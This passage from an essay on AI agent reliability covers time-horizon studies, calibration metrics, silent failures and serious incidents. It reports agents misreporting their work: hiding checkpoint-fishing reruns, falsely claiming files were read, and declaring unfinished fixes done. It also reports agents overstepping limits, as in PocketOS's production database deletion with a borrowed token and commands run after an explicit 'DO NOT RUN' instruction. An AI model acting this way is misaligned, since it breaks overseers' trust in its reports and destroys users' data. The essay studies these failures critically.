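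GPT-5 was therefore more like agent A, which always solved the same tasks, than like agent B, which succeeded or failed by chance on every task. Ord allows for this, noting that some tasks may be harder per minute than others, each with its own hazard rate. The formula could then hold for each task even if no single half-life described the agent across all of them.

The kind of work matters as well as its length. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) tested ten open-source models on 396 tasks, divided equally among software engineering, web research and document processing, and among four lengths, from tasks that take a person under five minutes to those that take over two hours. Each model attempted each task three times in each of two scaffolds, which produced 23,392 completed runs. Every task had weighted parts, so models could earn partial credit. In one programming task, identifying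 the cause of a slow database query earned 25% of the marks and an effective fix another 35%.

The average software engineering score fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while the document processing score fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. A single hazard rate per hour of human work can't explain both results. One likely reason is that human time is a poor guide to how much an agent has to do. A long report may take a person an afternoon to read and an agent one tool call. Khanal and colleagues found in a pilot study that human time and the number of tool calls diverged, so they recorded the expected number of tool calls separately. The scores include partial credit, though, so an agent can average 0.71 while fully completing few tasks.

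Success rates also differed more from task to task when the tasks were longer. For the strongest of the ten models, the variance in success rates was at least 2.37 times as high among long tasks as among short ones. For the middle group, it was at most 1.26 times as high. The researchers interpret a high ratio as a sign of ability, which makes sense because a weak model fails nearly all long tasks, so its results vary little, while a stronger model solves some of them. The split between tasks GPT-5 always solved and tasks it never solved is the same pattern.

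Khanal and colleagues found that the strongest models were also the most prone to "meltdown", in which an agent stops making coherent progress and starts looping, contradicting itself or inventing tool results. They detected meltdown from a sudden rise in the disorder of the last few tool calls, and found it in up to 19% of runs. They think this is because the stronger models attempted more ambitious plans. Meltdown breaks the assumption that errors are independent, because a confused agent tends to stay confused.

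*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested the compounding formula more directly, using artificial tasks whose number of steps could be set exactly. The nine models were small or old by late-2026 standards: Llama models with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters, two Qwen2.5 models, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. They kept account balances up to date, tracked a variable through a list of changes, edited a string of letters, or followed a hidden chain in which the agent had to inspect each link to see the next.

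In 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task, a constant chance of success per step described the decline better than a straight line or a sudden drop did, which supports the formula. The formula fits less well on the hidden chain, the task that most resembles an agent's real work. Qwen2.5-72B always succeeded with two or four steps and succeeded 87% of the time with eight. At a constant error rate, it would have succeeded about 76% of the time with sixteen steps, but it succeeded only 13% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 67% with eight steps to 27% with sixteen, where the formula gives 45%. The scores are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests only fifteen attempts at each length, but Qwen's drop is far too large to be chance.

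Mittal also reports that accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third, and concludes that the hazard rate rises during a run. But in the account-balance task, one wrong entry can make every later balance wrong, and Mittal found that agents rarely recovered after a first error. Accuracy averaged over all runs would therefore fall even if the chance of a first error stayed the same. Showing a rising hazard rate would require counting only the runs that were still correct at each point. The decline does confirm the assumption of no recovery, at least for these models.

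Mittal also gives a mean success rate of 0.61 per step and projects 42% success on eight-step tasks, but 0.61 to the eighth power is only about 2%. The two figures could be consistent if they are averages over models and tasks with very different error rates, but then a deployer can't use 0.61 to predict how a particular agent will perform.

The amount of text an agent accumulates may not explain why it does worse over long runs. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers that tested no models itself, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) warn against equating long tasks with long texts, since a scaffold can keep the text short during a long task by summarizing as it goes. Mittal tested the two separately. Shortening the history that the models could see, while keeping the number of steps the same, made their success fall faster. Giving them all the steps in one message left the rate of decline about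 the same. Khanal and colleagues also found that a scaffold with added memory helped none of their ten models on long tasks. Developers often trim an agent's history to save money, but on this evidence, doing so may leave more tasks unfinished.

In their survey, Chen and colleagues describe typical failures on long tasks: losing track of an earlier decision, drifting away from the goal, or declaring a half-finished job done. These failures all depend on what happened earlier in the run, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed risk per step. They also report that the same model completes longer tasks in a better scaffold, so a half-life, if an agent has one, describes the model and scaffold together. They list as an open question whether any general theory can predict reliability on long tasks.

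### METR's update of November 2026

Time horizons have become much longer since Ord wrote. On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), which uses a new set of tasks that includes much longer and more open-ended work. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. On METR's usual measure, this means that they succeed about half the time. The horizon has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months, about twice as fast as in the original study.

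Progress is much less clear on work that needs judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs good enough to use. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. However, METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas a year earlier it had rated every model clearly below. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) plausibly attributes the gap to how models are trained. Developers reward correct results, which works well for code and mathematics because software can check the answer, but less well where success is vague or takes a long time to confirm.

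Estimates of long horizons are uncertain. METR had warned in May that its previous task set could not give reliable measurements above 16 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), written by a METR employee, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The set had few very long tasks, and METR had often estimated how long a task would take a person because nobody had been timed doing it. In the November set, human times are still mostly estimates, and there are few judgement tasks.

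The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than their absolute length. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger task set in January, the new horizons mostly fell within the old margins of error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous LessWrong writer, varied the treatment of human working times in METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if the human times were consistently too high or too low by as much as one person's time usually differs from another's, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. A horizon estimated at 40 hours could then really be 17 hours or 92 hours.

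### From benchmark tasks to a company's own work

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, and software can check most of the results. METR found early on that agents did worse on messier tasks, and also when people judged their work as a whole instead of running automatic tests on it. Companies have since begun to publish records of how agents do on the jobs employees give them.

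OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents affect the company's own research. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take two to four hours. Under Ord's formula, an agent with a 40-hour horizon would complete about 95% of three-hour tasks. Success again varied widely with the kind of work. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models.

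*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses such records from OpenAI and Google to dispute forecasts based on METR's chart. At 80% success, horizons extrapolated from the chart were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Faisal gives the real-work horizons as an adjusted 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The comparison is indirect, because Naam converted the models' scores on a general capability index into task lengths instead of using METR's measurements of them. Some of the employees' tasks may also have been impossible for anyone, an objection that Naam addresses. But these problems would have to be very large to explain a gap of more than thirtyfold.

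Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reached a similar conclusion using a different method. The research group Epoch AI gave six current models tasks from its own work. None of the models, including the two that lead Epoch's capability index, met the standard it sets for employees.

### Why METR reports no 99% horizon

Many deployers need an agent to succeed far more than 50% or even 80% of the time. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes it hard to design them and to time people doing them. An agent would have to complete about 300 independent tasks without a failure before anyone could be 95% confident that its true success rate was at least 99%, and running the same hundred tasks three times each wouldn't be enough because the repeated runs aren't independent.

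If one task in a hundred has a wrong answer key, an agent that does everything correctly scores 99%. Its measured 99% horizon, the length of task it can complete 99% of the time, then depends as much on faults in the test as on the agent's ability. A fault rate that small hardly affects a 50% horizon.

Extending a fitted curve doesn't solve the problem, because the result depends on the choice of curve. For GPT-5, Ord's formula gives a 99% horizon of about two minutes, while a logistic curve drawn through the model's 50% and 80% horizons gives about half a minute, even though both curves have the same 50% horizon.

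### What a rising horizon tells a deployer

In METR's original study, the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213. METR expects the unmeasured horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend. Under Ord's formula, halving an agent's hazard rate doubles its horizon at every success rate, which would explain such a trend. If this is right, a deployer who needs a 99% success rate only has to wait, because the 99% horizon will reach any given length about six doublings after the 50% horizon does. That is about three and a half years at the original pace and less than two years at the present one.

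This argument is reasonable and may well be right for tasks like METR's. But it rests on measurements at 50% and 80% success rates, and the failures that remain at 99% may have other causes. An ambiguous instruction, or a tool that fails without signalling an error, can stop an agent from completing a two-minute task, and neither becomes rarer just because models get better at week-long programming jobs. In Naam's figures, OpenAI's 80% horizon on its internal tasks also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the METR-based extrapolation, which suggests that the pace may not carry over to ordinary work.

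A rising 50% horizon is therefore good evidence that agents can attempt longer jobs than before, and a reason to retry work they couldn't do a year ago, with a person reviewing the result. Like any benchmark score, it doesn't measure how often agents fail at an airline's or a software company's own tasks.

A deployer can also limit how long errors compound by checking the work in parts. Under Ord's formula, an agent with a 40-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing a 40-hour job in one go. If the deployer divides the job into eight five-hour parts and checks each one, the agent completes each part about 92% of the time, and redoing the failed parts adds less than one extra part's work on average. Mittal recommends checking every step wherever the checks require few resources. Checks help only if the job divides cleanly, the check catches the failure, and a second attempt has a fair chance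 of succeeding. On tasks like the one-third that GPT-5 failed on every attempt, the agent would fail the same part again.

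## Predictable failure and silent failure

When a deployer checks every part of an agent's work, most of the time goes on parts the agent got right. A deployer would rather check only the outputs likely to be wrong. That works if something identifies them, such as low stated confidence or an admission in the agent's report.

### Two agents that are right 90% of the time

Suppose two agents each complete 1,000 tasks and get 900 right. Agent C marks 150 tasks as uncertain, including all 100 that it got wrong, so a reviewer can find every error by reading those 150. Agent D marks none, so the reviewer would have to read all 1,000 to be sure of finding every error. If the reviewer read 150 of D's tasks at random, they would find about 15 of its 100 errors.

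An agent that fails more often, but in known places, can even be worth more than one that fails rarely and at random. Suppose C now fails on 200 tasks, all within 300 that it marks, while D improves and fails on only 50. A reviewer who has time for 300 tasks and recognises every error in them can remove all of C's errors, but will find only about 15 of D's and leave 35. Without a reviewer, C's marks are useless and D is the better agent. How much money the reduced checking saves depends on what errors and checks cost.

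Pan and colleagues similarly count it as reliable behaviour when an agent detects that its reasoning is incomplete or unsupported, stops, and hands the task to a person. A benchmark that scores only completed tasks would count this as a failure.

### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Rabanser and colleagues measure predictability in three ways. Each uses an agent's stated confidence c, between 0 and 1, and the outcome y, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

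*Calibration* is the agreement between stated confidence and the actual success rate. The researchers sort N results into groups with similar confidence and calculate

P_cal = 1 − Σ (n_b/N) × |ȳ_b − c̄_b|,

where n_b is the number of results in group b, ȳ_b is the share that succeeded and c̄_b is their average confidence. An agent that always says 90% and is right 55% of the time scores 0.65.

*Discrimination* is whether confidence is higher for successes than for failures. Researchers usually measure it with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the share of all success-failure pairs in which the success has the higher confidence. A perfect ranking scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. Ties usually count as half a point, but the formula printed in the study gives them nothing, so an agent whose confidence never varied would score 0 instead of 0.5.

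The *Brier score* is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome. The study subtracts it from 1 so that higher is better:

P_Brier = 1 − (1/N) × Σ (c_i − y_i)².

Suppose agent D gives every output a confidence of 90% and is right 90% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated. Each success has a squared error of 0.1², or 0.01, and each failure has one of 0.9², or 0.81. The average is 0.09, so D scores 0.91 on the study's Brier measure. But because its confidence is the same for every output, it can't show anyone which ones to check. Agent C might give 100% for its unmarked tasks and 33% for the marked ones, a third of which succeed.

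| | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Calibration | 1 | 1 |
| Discrimination (a tie counts half) | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| Brier measure | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Tasks to read to find every error | 150 | 1,000 |

The two Brier figures are close because accuracy also raises the score. A calibrated agent that states the same confidence every time scores 1 − a(1 − a), where a is its accuracy, so the improved D, at 95%, scores 0.95. The weaker C has 200 failures, which fall within 300 marked tasks. It scores 0.93, although it leaves a reviewer with fewer errors.

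The researchers say that the Brier score rewards agents only when their confidence is both calibrated and well ranked. This is roughly true when comparing two equally accurate agents, but not when their accuracy differs. The researchers use the Brier score alone to measure predictability, which helps explain why predictability rose so closely with accuracy across the study's fifteen models.

### What the Princeton study found

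Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially in Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench, the customer-service simulation, but not on GAIA, the set of research questions, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. An agent can get better at estimating how often it succeeds without getting better at telling which of its answers are wrong.

All the agents were severely overconfident on τ-bench, with only modest improvement in newer Claude models. Rabanser and colleagues also tested *selective prediction*, in which a deployer keeps only the answers with the highest confidence. If agents are more confident when they are right, accuracy should rise as the deployer keeps fewer answers. On τ-bench, most agents did no better than random selection, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 showed modest ability. On GAIA, most agents showed some ability.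 The τ-bench test used only 26 airline tasks, so the result for an accurate agent depends on a handful of failures.

Some apparent overconfidence comes from errors in the test. Dropping the 24 airline tasks with known errors improved calibration more than any other measure. An agent that solves a task correctly, and says so, looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

### Why asking the agent is a weak test

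The team asked the agent for its confidence only after it had finished. The agent received the full record of its run and questions to consider, such as whether it had encountered errors and completed every step. It then had to reply with one number from 0 to 100. If the software couldn't read the reply, it estimated confidence from the number of errors during the run.

This method has obvious weaknesses. The model that did the work also judges it, using the same record that may have misled it. The questions focus on visible problems, so the model can miss a wrong item number that a database accepted without an error message. The model also answers only after the agent has acted, so a low score can trigger a review of a draft but can't stop a refund that has already gone out.

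Rabanser and colleagues chose self-assessment because ordinary customers can use it. Developers of leading models don't expose the internal probabilities that might give a better estimate. Training a separate predictor requires labelled examples, and asking a second model to judge adds cost and delay. Their results therefore show what a customer can learn by asking the agent, which may be less than an outside observer could learn from watching its behaviour.

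### Reports that overstate success

Few users ask for a confidence figure. They read the agent's closing report, and if the agent presents unfinished or faulty work as done, they may have no reason to check it. The result is a *silent failure*, which the agent does not report and the user does not notice at the time.

Epoch AI came across such reports in October 2026 when it tested whether models could do AI research unaided. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the test. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a training method as good as a recently published one that they had not seen. Sol achieved 15% of the published method's improvement, and Fable achieved no real improvement.

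The write-ups made the work look better than it was. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which lets a useless method score well by luck, and their transcripts show that they recognised this. Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups described the methods at length but barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. These descriptions misled by omission, though Owen and Bye point out that they were not directly untrue, and the researchers had to check every result.

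Newer models did the same. GPT-6 Astra, whose training data probably included the published method, based its entry on a partial copy of that method without naming it. Epoch's test used only one research problem, so it can't show how common such write-ups are.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* reports a rate for a more ordinary job, reviewing files. Twelve models reviewed sets of files in five scenarios, including a security audit, a release check and a planning brief for a software team. All the files fitted within each model's context window. The researchers searched each run's record for lines that appeared in only one file, and credited an agent with reading a file if it had seen even one such line.

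Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 68% of 1,140 runs. In 53% of these incomplete reviews, the agent falsely claimed to have read everything, and in another 27% it did not mention the gap. Agents admitted the gap in only 20%, although the instructions had asked them to explain how they chose what to review. The combined share of false claims and omissions ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

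The researchers had also planted defects in the files, and the agents missed many of them.

| Type of review | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| Read something from every file | 32% |
| Incomplete, gap not mentioned | 42% |
| Incomplete, falsely claimed as complete | 58% |
| Incomplete, gap admitted | 77% |

The reviews that admitted a gap missed the most, partly because they were more common in the scenario with the hardest defects to find. But their readers know that the review is incomplete and can ask for the rest, while readers of a review that falsely claims to be complete have no such warning. The 77% is therefore less dangerous than the 58%, for the same reason that C can be worth more than D.

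The scenarios were deliberately demanding because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behaviour, and the researchers warn against applying the rates to all agent work. They suggest that training may have caused the behaviour. If the people or programs that grade a model can't tell finished work from a convincing report of it, training rewards both. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that models always did what they reported, and never learned to distinguish doing the work from reporting it. The study didn't test either explanation. OpenAI blamed graders that couldn't spot unfinished work for false claims by its earlier o3 model, and responded by rewarding honest admissions of failure. Its later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 94% of their incomplete reviews.

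### False reports in real coding work

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) provides similar evidence from real projects. It compared one report from each of 435 logged coding sessions with the record of what the agent had done, and found that 37% of the reports contained at least one claim that the record contradicted or did not support. The paper's figures for its detection software imply that about one in five individual claims was faulty, so most claims were accurate.

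The researchers also classified 339 faulty claims that agents admitted were wrong after users challenged them. In 69% of these, the agent had overstated its success, often after doing real work. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done", but it had sent the work to the wrong repository. Another reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" when the healthy system was still running the old version. The passing tests and the healthy system were real and would have reassured a user, but neither showed that the changes had reached the right place.

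After someone challenged a false claim, fixing the problem took a median of three more user messages and about six minutes of recorded agent time, though one case in ten took more than half an hour. These figures cover only false claims that someone caught.

### Whether users notice

Those users often found out by trying the software. In one case, an agent reported that it had repaired a database, but the user restarted the server and saw the same errors. Most problems in coding sessions surface in a similar way. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen et al., 2026) identified 16,118 breakdowns in 20,574 real sessions, and 23% involved an agent misreporting its own work. When the conversation showed a problem being resolved, the agent had acted after the user objected in 91% of cases and corrected itself unprompted in only 3%.

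Tang and colleagues could count only the breakdowns that users raised. Yang and colleagues started from 1,221 user complaints about false reports in a collection of 5,785 sessions, so at most about a fifth of the sessions contained such a complaint. More than a third of the individual reports they sampled contained a faulty claim. The two figures come from different methods, and some developers will have fixed a fault without mentioning it, but the gap suggests that many false claims go unchallenged.

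Unlike a programmer, who can run the program, an airline customer can't look inside the airline's database to check an agent's work. In the simulated conversations that Advani studied, false claims of success made up 48% of failures on retail tasks and a similar share on airline tasks. They made up only 3% of failures on telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently, for instance by looking at the phone that needed fixing. Advani treats the link between customers' ability to check and fewer false claims as a hypothesis, because only one domain allowed such checks and it produced 15 false successes.

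The same pattern appears outside conversation. Advani also examined agents that handled email, calendars, payments and shopping. When they finished, the agents recorded "success" or "fail" in a database. Of the failed runs with a recorded status, the agents had marked 76% as "success". The models were from 2024 or earlier, so the figure is weak evidence about current ones.

### Choosing what to check without asking the agent

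When deployers can't rely on an agent's confidence or its report, one common alternative is to have a second language model read the conversation and judge whether the agent succeeded. Advani tried five such judges with several sets of instructions, and none scored above 0.65 for discrimination, where 0.5 is guessing. Giving them the full task specification hardly helped. The judges tended to accept confident closing words as evidence that the work was done.

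Advani got better results from a much simpler program, a classifier trained on the words and phrases in agents' closing messages. It scored about 0.83 on tasks outside its training data and can help people choose which conversations to check. In 1,000 conversations like those in the test, about 70 would end in a false claim of success. If people read 100 conversations picked by the classifier, they would find about 50 of these false claims, compared with about seven in a random 100. For the same amount of reading, the best judge would have caught 13% of the false claims and the classifier 72%.

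The classifier doesn't transfer well between domains. It scored below 0.7 when trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse. Advani estimates that a new domain needs 50 to 100 labelled examples each of false and genuine success, which a company can collect only by checking some work thoroughly first.

Some language models do better as judges. Yang and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to build a detector that compares each claim in a coding report with the record of the agent's actions, guided by a list of common faults. It caught 87% of the faulty claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were faulty. The same model caught 60% when simply asked to find any unfaithful claims. The researchers wrote both the list of faults and the answer key, which probably favours the detector. Still, a stronger model that checks each claim against the record seems to avoid much of the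 trouble that Advani's judges had with confident language.

### Whether users can learn an agent's weak spots

People who use an agent every day may learn where it fails, even if it gives no warning. Tang and colleagues found some support for this. After a session with a breakdown, the next session in the same project had a 52% chance of another, compared with 34% after a session without one, and the same kinds of problem tended to recur. A developer who has twice seen an agent give malformed commands has good reason to watch its commands. However, the pattern may partly reflect difficult projects or demanding users rather than a lasting weakness of the agent.

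Users also learn only from the failures they notice. A retailer whose agent falsely confirms refunds may believe that the agent handles refunds well until customers complain.

What users learn about a model can also go out of date when the model changes. In the Princeton results on GAIA, Claude Opus 4.5 was among the best calibrated models, while the later Opus 4.7 consistently understated its chances of success. A company that reviewed everything below 80% confidence with the older model would send too much work to its reviewers after the upgrade. It would need to recheck a sample of tasks and set a new threshold.

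### Whether better models fail less visibly

Better models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones might be harder to see. Some of the evidence from coding fits this. Tang and colleagues found that breakdowns became less frequent per user message between February 2025 and April 2026. Over that period, the share of breakdowns that were faulty code fell, while the share that were inaccurate self-reports rose.

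False reports can make up a growing share of a falling total without increasing in number. The evidence for a growing share is also weaker than it looks, because although the share rose in both code-editor and command-line sessions when the researchers analysed them separately, neither rise was statistically significant. Some of the overall increase may have occurred because command-line sessions, where false reports are more common, became a larger part of the data over time.

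The file-review experiment separates the two questions better. GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger model than GPT-5.6 Luna, left files unread in 59 of 100 runs, compared with Luna's 78. But 95% of Sol's incomplete reviews were misleading, almost the same as Luna's 96%. In total, Sol produced 56 misleading reviews and Luna 75. The researchers found no effect of capability on honesty about incomplete work within either the GPT or the Claude family. On this evidence, stronger models fail silently less often because they fail less often, and the failures that remain are about as likely to be silent as those of weaker models.

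As agents become more accurate, silent failures become less common unless the share of failures that are silent rises enough to offset the improvement. If an agent fails on 100 tasks in 1,000 and 45% of those failures are silent, it leaves 45 silent failures. If it failed on only 50 tasks, 90% of the failures would have to be silent to leave as many. None of these studies found a change that large between one generation of models and the next. The share varies more between developers. Among the eight models in Advani's customer-service data, the share of failures that ended in a false claim of success ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a reasoning model that tended to argue that an action must have worked instead of checking whether it had.

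Rarer errors are harder to find. A reviewer who reads tasks at random finds an error about once in ten tasks when an agent is 90% accurate, and once in a hundred when it is 99% accurate. Each error then takes ten times as much reading to find, unless confidence or some other signal also gets better at identifying errors.

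## Rare errors with severe effects, and actions beyond what was authorised

Most reviewers will miss an error that occurs once in ten thousand tasks. How much that matters depends on the error's *severity*, which is how much harm it does, including whether anyone can undo it. If an airline's AI agent overcharges a customer, staff can refund the money the next day. If the agent cancels the wrong reservation, staff can restore it only until another customer buys the seat. If the agent sends one passenger's passport number to another, nobody can take the information back.

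### Why averages hide severe failures

Suppose one agent overcharges a customer by $10 in one of every hundred jobs, and another destroys data worth $1 million in one of every ten million jobs. Both lose 10 cents per job on average. The first agent's losses appear in every month's accounts, so its deployer can plan for them. The second agent's deployer could use it for years without a loss and conclude that it was safe, before a single error ruined the business.

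Accuracy hides the difference completely, because it counts each failed task once, whatever the failure did. Rabanser and colleagues therefore score safety with two measures of its own. *Compliance* is the share of runs in which the agent broke none of a set of rules, such as a ban on exposing personal data. *Harm severity* covers only the runs in which the agent did break a rule. Each of these runs gets a weight w for its worst violation, which is 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. In symbols,

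S_comp = (runs without a violation) / (all runs)

S_harm = 1 − (average w over the runs with a violation).

Higher is better on both. The researchers then combine them with a classical formula from risk analysis, which multiplies the probability of a violation by its expected severity:

R_saf = 1 − (1 − S_comp) × (1 − S_harm).

The combined score has the same weakness as the average loss of 10 cents. Suppose that in 100 runs, agent E commits one catastrophic violation and agent F commits four minor ones, each in a different run.

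| | Agent E | Agent F |
|---|---|---|
| Violations in 100 runs | 1 catastrophic | 4 minor |
| Compliance | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Harm severity (higher is milder) | 0 | 0.75 |
| Combined safety score | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The combined score does not distinguish between the two agents, and a buyer who looked only at compliance would choose E. The harm score can also mislead, because it can fall when an agent improves. An agent with four minor violations and one catastrophic violation in 100 runs has a harm score of 0.6. If its developers eliminate the four minor violations, the score drops to 0.

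The weights are also a problem. The scale stops at 1, so a severe violation counts as four minor ones whether it exposes one customer's address or destroys all of a company's records. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, a collection of 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, gives an idea of how much the weights matter. A language model rated 38.1% of the incidents as minor, 17.1% as significant and 3.4% as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. Nearly all the others did no real damage. With weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, the severe incidents account for 16% of the total harm, but if each level does ten times as much harm as the one below it, they account for 62%. Nobody verified the complaints, so the proportions are only illustrative.

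Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score and advise treating it as a hard constraint, so that good scores elsewhere can't make up for a decline in safety. To apply that constraint, a deployer would do better to set separate limits on minor and severe violations than to use the score that combines them.

### Violations on the airline tasks

On τ-bench, the researchers had a language model read each complete conversation and look for violations of four rules. The agent had to refuse unauthorised changes, charge and refund the correct amounts, verify the customer's identity, and resist attempts to persuade it to break the airline's policy. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model, which the researchers attributed to the difficulty of exact arithmetic in transactions.

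The newest models broke the rules much less often than older ones, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. The most common violation was a wrong charge, which an airline can usually correct if it notices. More rarely, an agent skips the identity check and may give a stranger access to a customer's account, which is much harder to put right.

Each agent made only 130 runs, which is too few to measure very rare failures reliably. Even if an agent committed no severe violations and its runs were independent, its true rate could be as high as 2.3% (at 95% confidence). At that rate, an airline handling 10,000 requests a day would have 230 severe violations a day. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 runs with no severe violations.

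The researchers acknowledge that the judge can also be wrong. Some apparent violations came from faults in the benchmark. Nearly every agent's safety score rose when the researchers dropped the 24 airline tasks with known errors.

### How PocketOS lost its database

Since severe failures are too rare for benchmarks of this size to measure, much of what people know about them comes from individual cases. One of the best documented is the deletion of PocketOS's production database in April 2026. PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Its founder was using Cursor, a popular coding agent tool, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as the model. The fullest accounts are by that founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, and by the company that hosted the data, Railway, through Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your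 database. Guardrails fix that*. In Crane's account, the events of Friday 24 April went as follows:

1. The agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's test environment when it found that some login credentials did not match.
2. It chose to fix the problem by deleting a *volume*, a unit of storage at Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It looked for a *token*, a string of characters that works as a password for software, and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove web domains.
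4. It sent Railway one command to delete the volume. Railway's system accepted the token and did not ask for confirmation.
5. The volume held the production database. Nine seconds later the database was gone, along with the backups that Railway stored with it.

The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect their cars, and the rental companies had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. PocketOS's newest clients were missing from the restored database, but the payment system kept billing them.

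Abdelwahab confirms that the agent used a token from the user's computer, that Railway's system treated its command like one from any other program, and that the deletion took effect immediately with no way to undo it. Someone deleting the same volume through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo it. The severity of the agent's action therefore depended on the route it used, and Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to that route.

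The two accounts disagree about the backups. Crane wrote that they were deleted with the volume, and quoted a line in Railway's documentation to that effect. Abdelwahab writes that the command only made them "look unavailable", and that Railway also keeps copies at another site for disaster recovery. The outcome supports Railway's account that the data survived. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that by 30 April both Crane and Railway were saying that the data was back. Stories that rely on Crane's first post, written before the recovery, therefore overstate the permanent loss. But more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether recovery was possible, and the data came back too late to prevent the disruption that Saturday.

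Crane and Abdelwahab also disagree about the token, though on either account PocketOS did not know what it could do. Crane complains that every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed and that this one had the broadest access available, but concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens made the broad kind the easiest to choose.

Crane is the only source for what happened before the deletion command. Both sides also had something at stake, since Crane blamed Cursor and Railway and had contacted lawyers, and Abdelwahab's post promotes Railway's products for agents.

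Crane's account includes the agent's reply when Crane asked why it had deleted the volume. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment and had not checked. Crane calls this a confession. The reply fits the facts but is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model given a record of a disaster and asked to explain it will probably write something apologetic and plausible, whatever led to the action. The faulty coding reports that Yang and colleagues found are another reason for caution.

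### Other incidents

Rabanser and colleagues cite two earlier cases from press reports. In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions not to. OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Both agents crossed a limit meant to prevent such actions, but the harm was very different because a shopper can often return an unwanted purchase, while a company without a backup may never recover its data.

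Crane lists other complaints about Cursor. In one, from December 2025, a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the instruction but then ran more commands, deleting files and shutting down programs that were running. A member of Cursor's staff later acknowledged a critical bug in the mode that should have restricted the agent. If that bug let the commands through, part of the fault lay in the scaffold.

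### Mistakes and overreach

These cases combine two kinds of failure that call for different remedies. An agent makes a *mistake* when it misjudges the effect of its action, and it *overreaches* when it works around a limit to finish its task. METR's catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* scores overreach by how far beyond its intended scope an agent "knowingly went". One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the agent would have done the same thing had it known what would happen. Better information would prevent a mistake but might not stop an agent from overreaching.

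The PocketOS incident has features of both error and unauthorised action. If the agent's own explanation is right, it mistook the data it deleted for test data. But after meeting an obstacle, it also searched for access that nobody had given it for the task and used a token meant for something else, which looks like overreach.

Changing one fact at a time shows that the mistake and the overreach were separate problems. If the volume had held only test data, the agent would have done little harm and few people would have heard about it, but it would still have used somebody else's token to delete storage without permission. If Crane had instead given the agent the token and told it to delete the test volume, it could still have deleted the production database by mistake, without overreaching. In the actual case, the agent gained the power to delete the database by overreaching, then used it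 on the wrong data by mistake.

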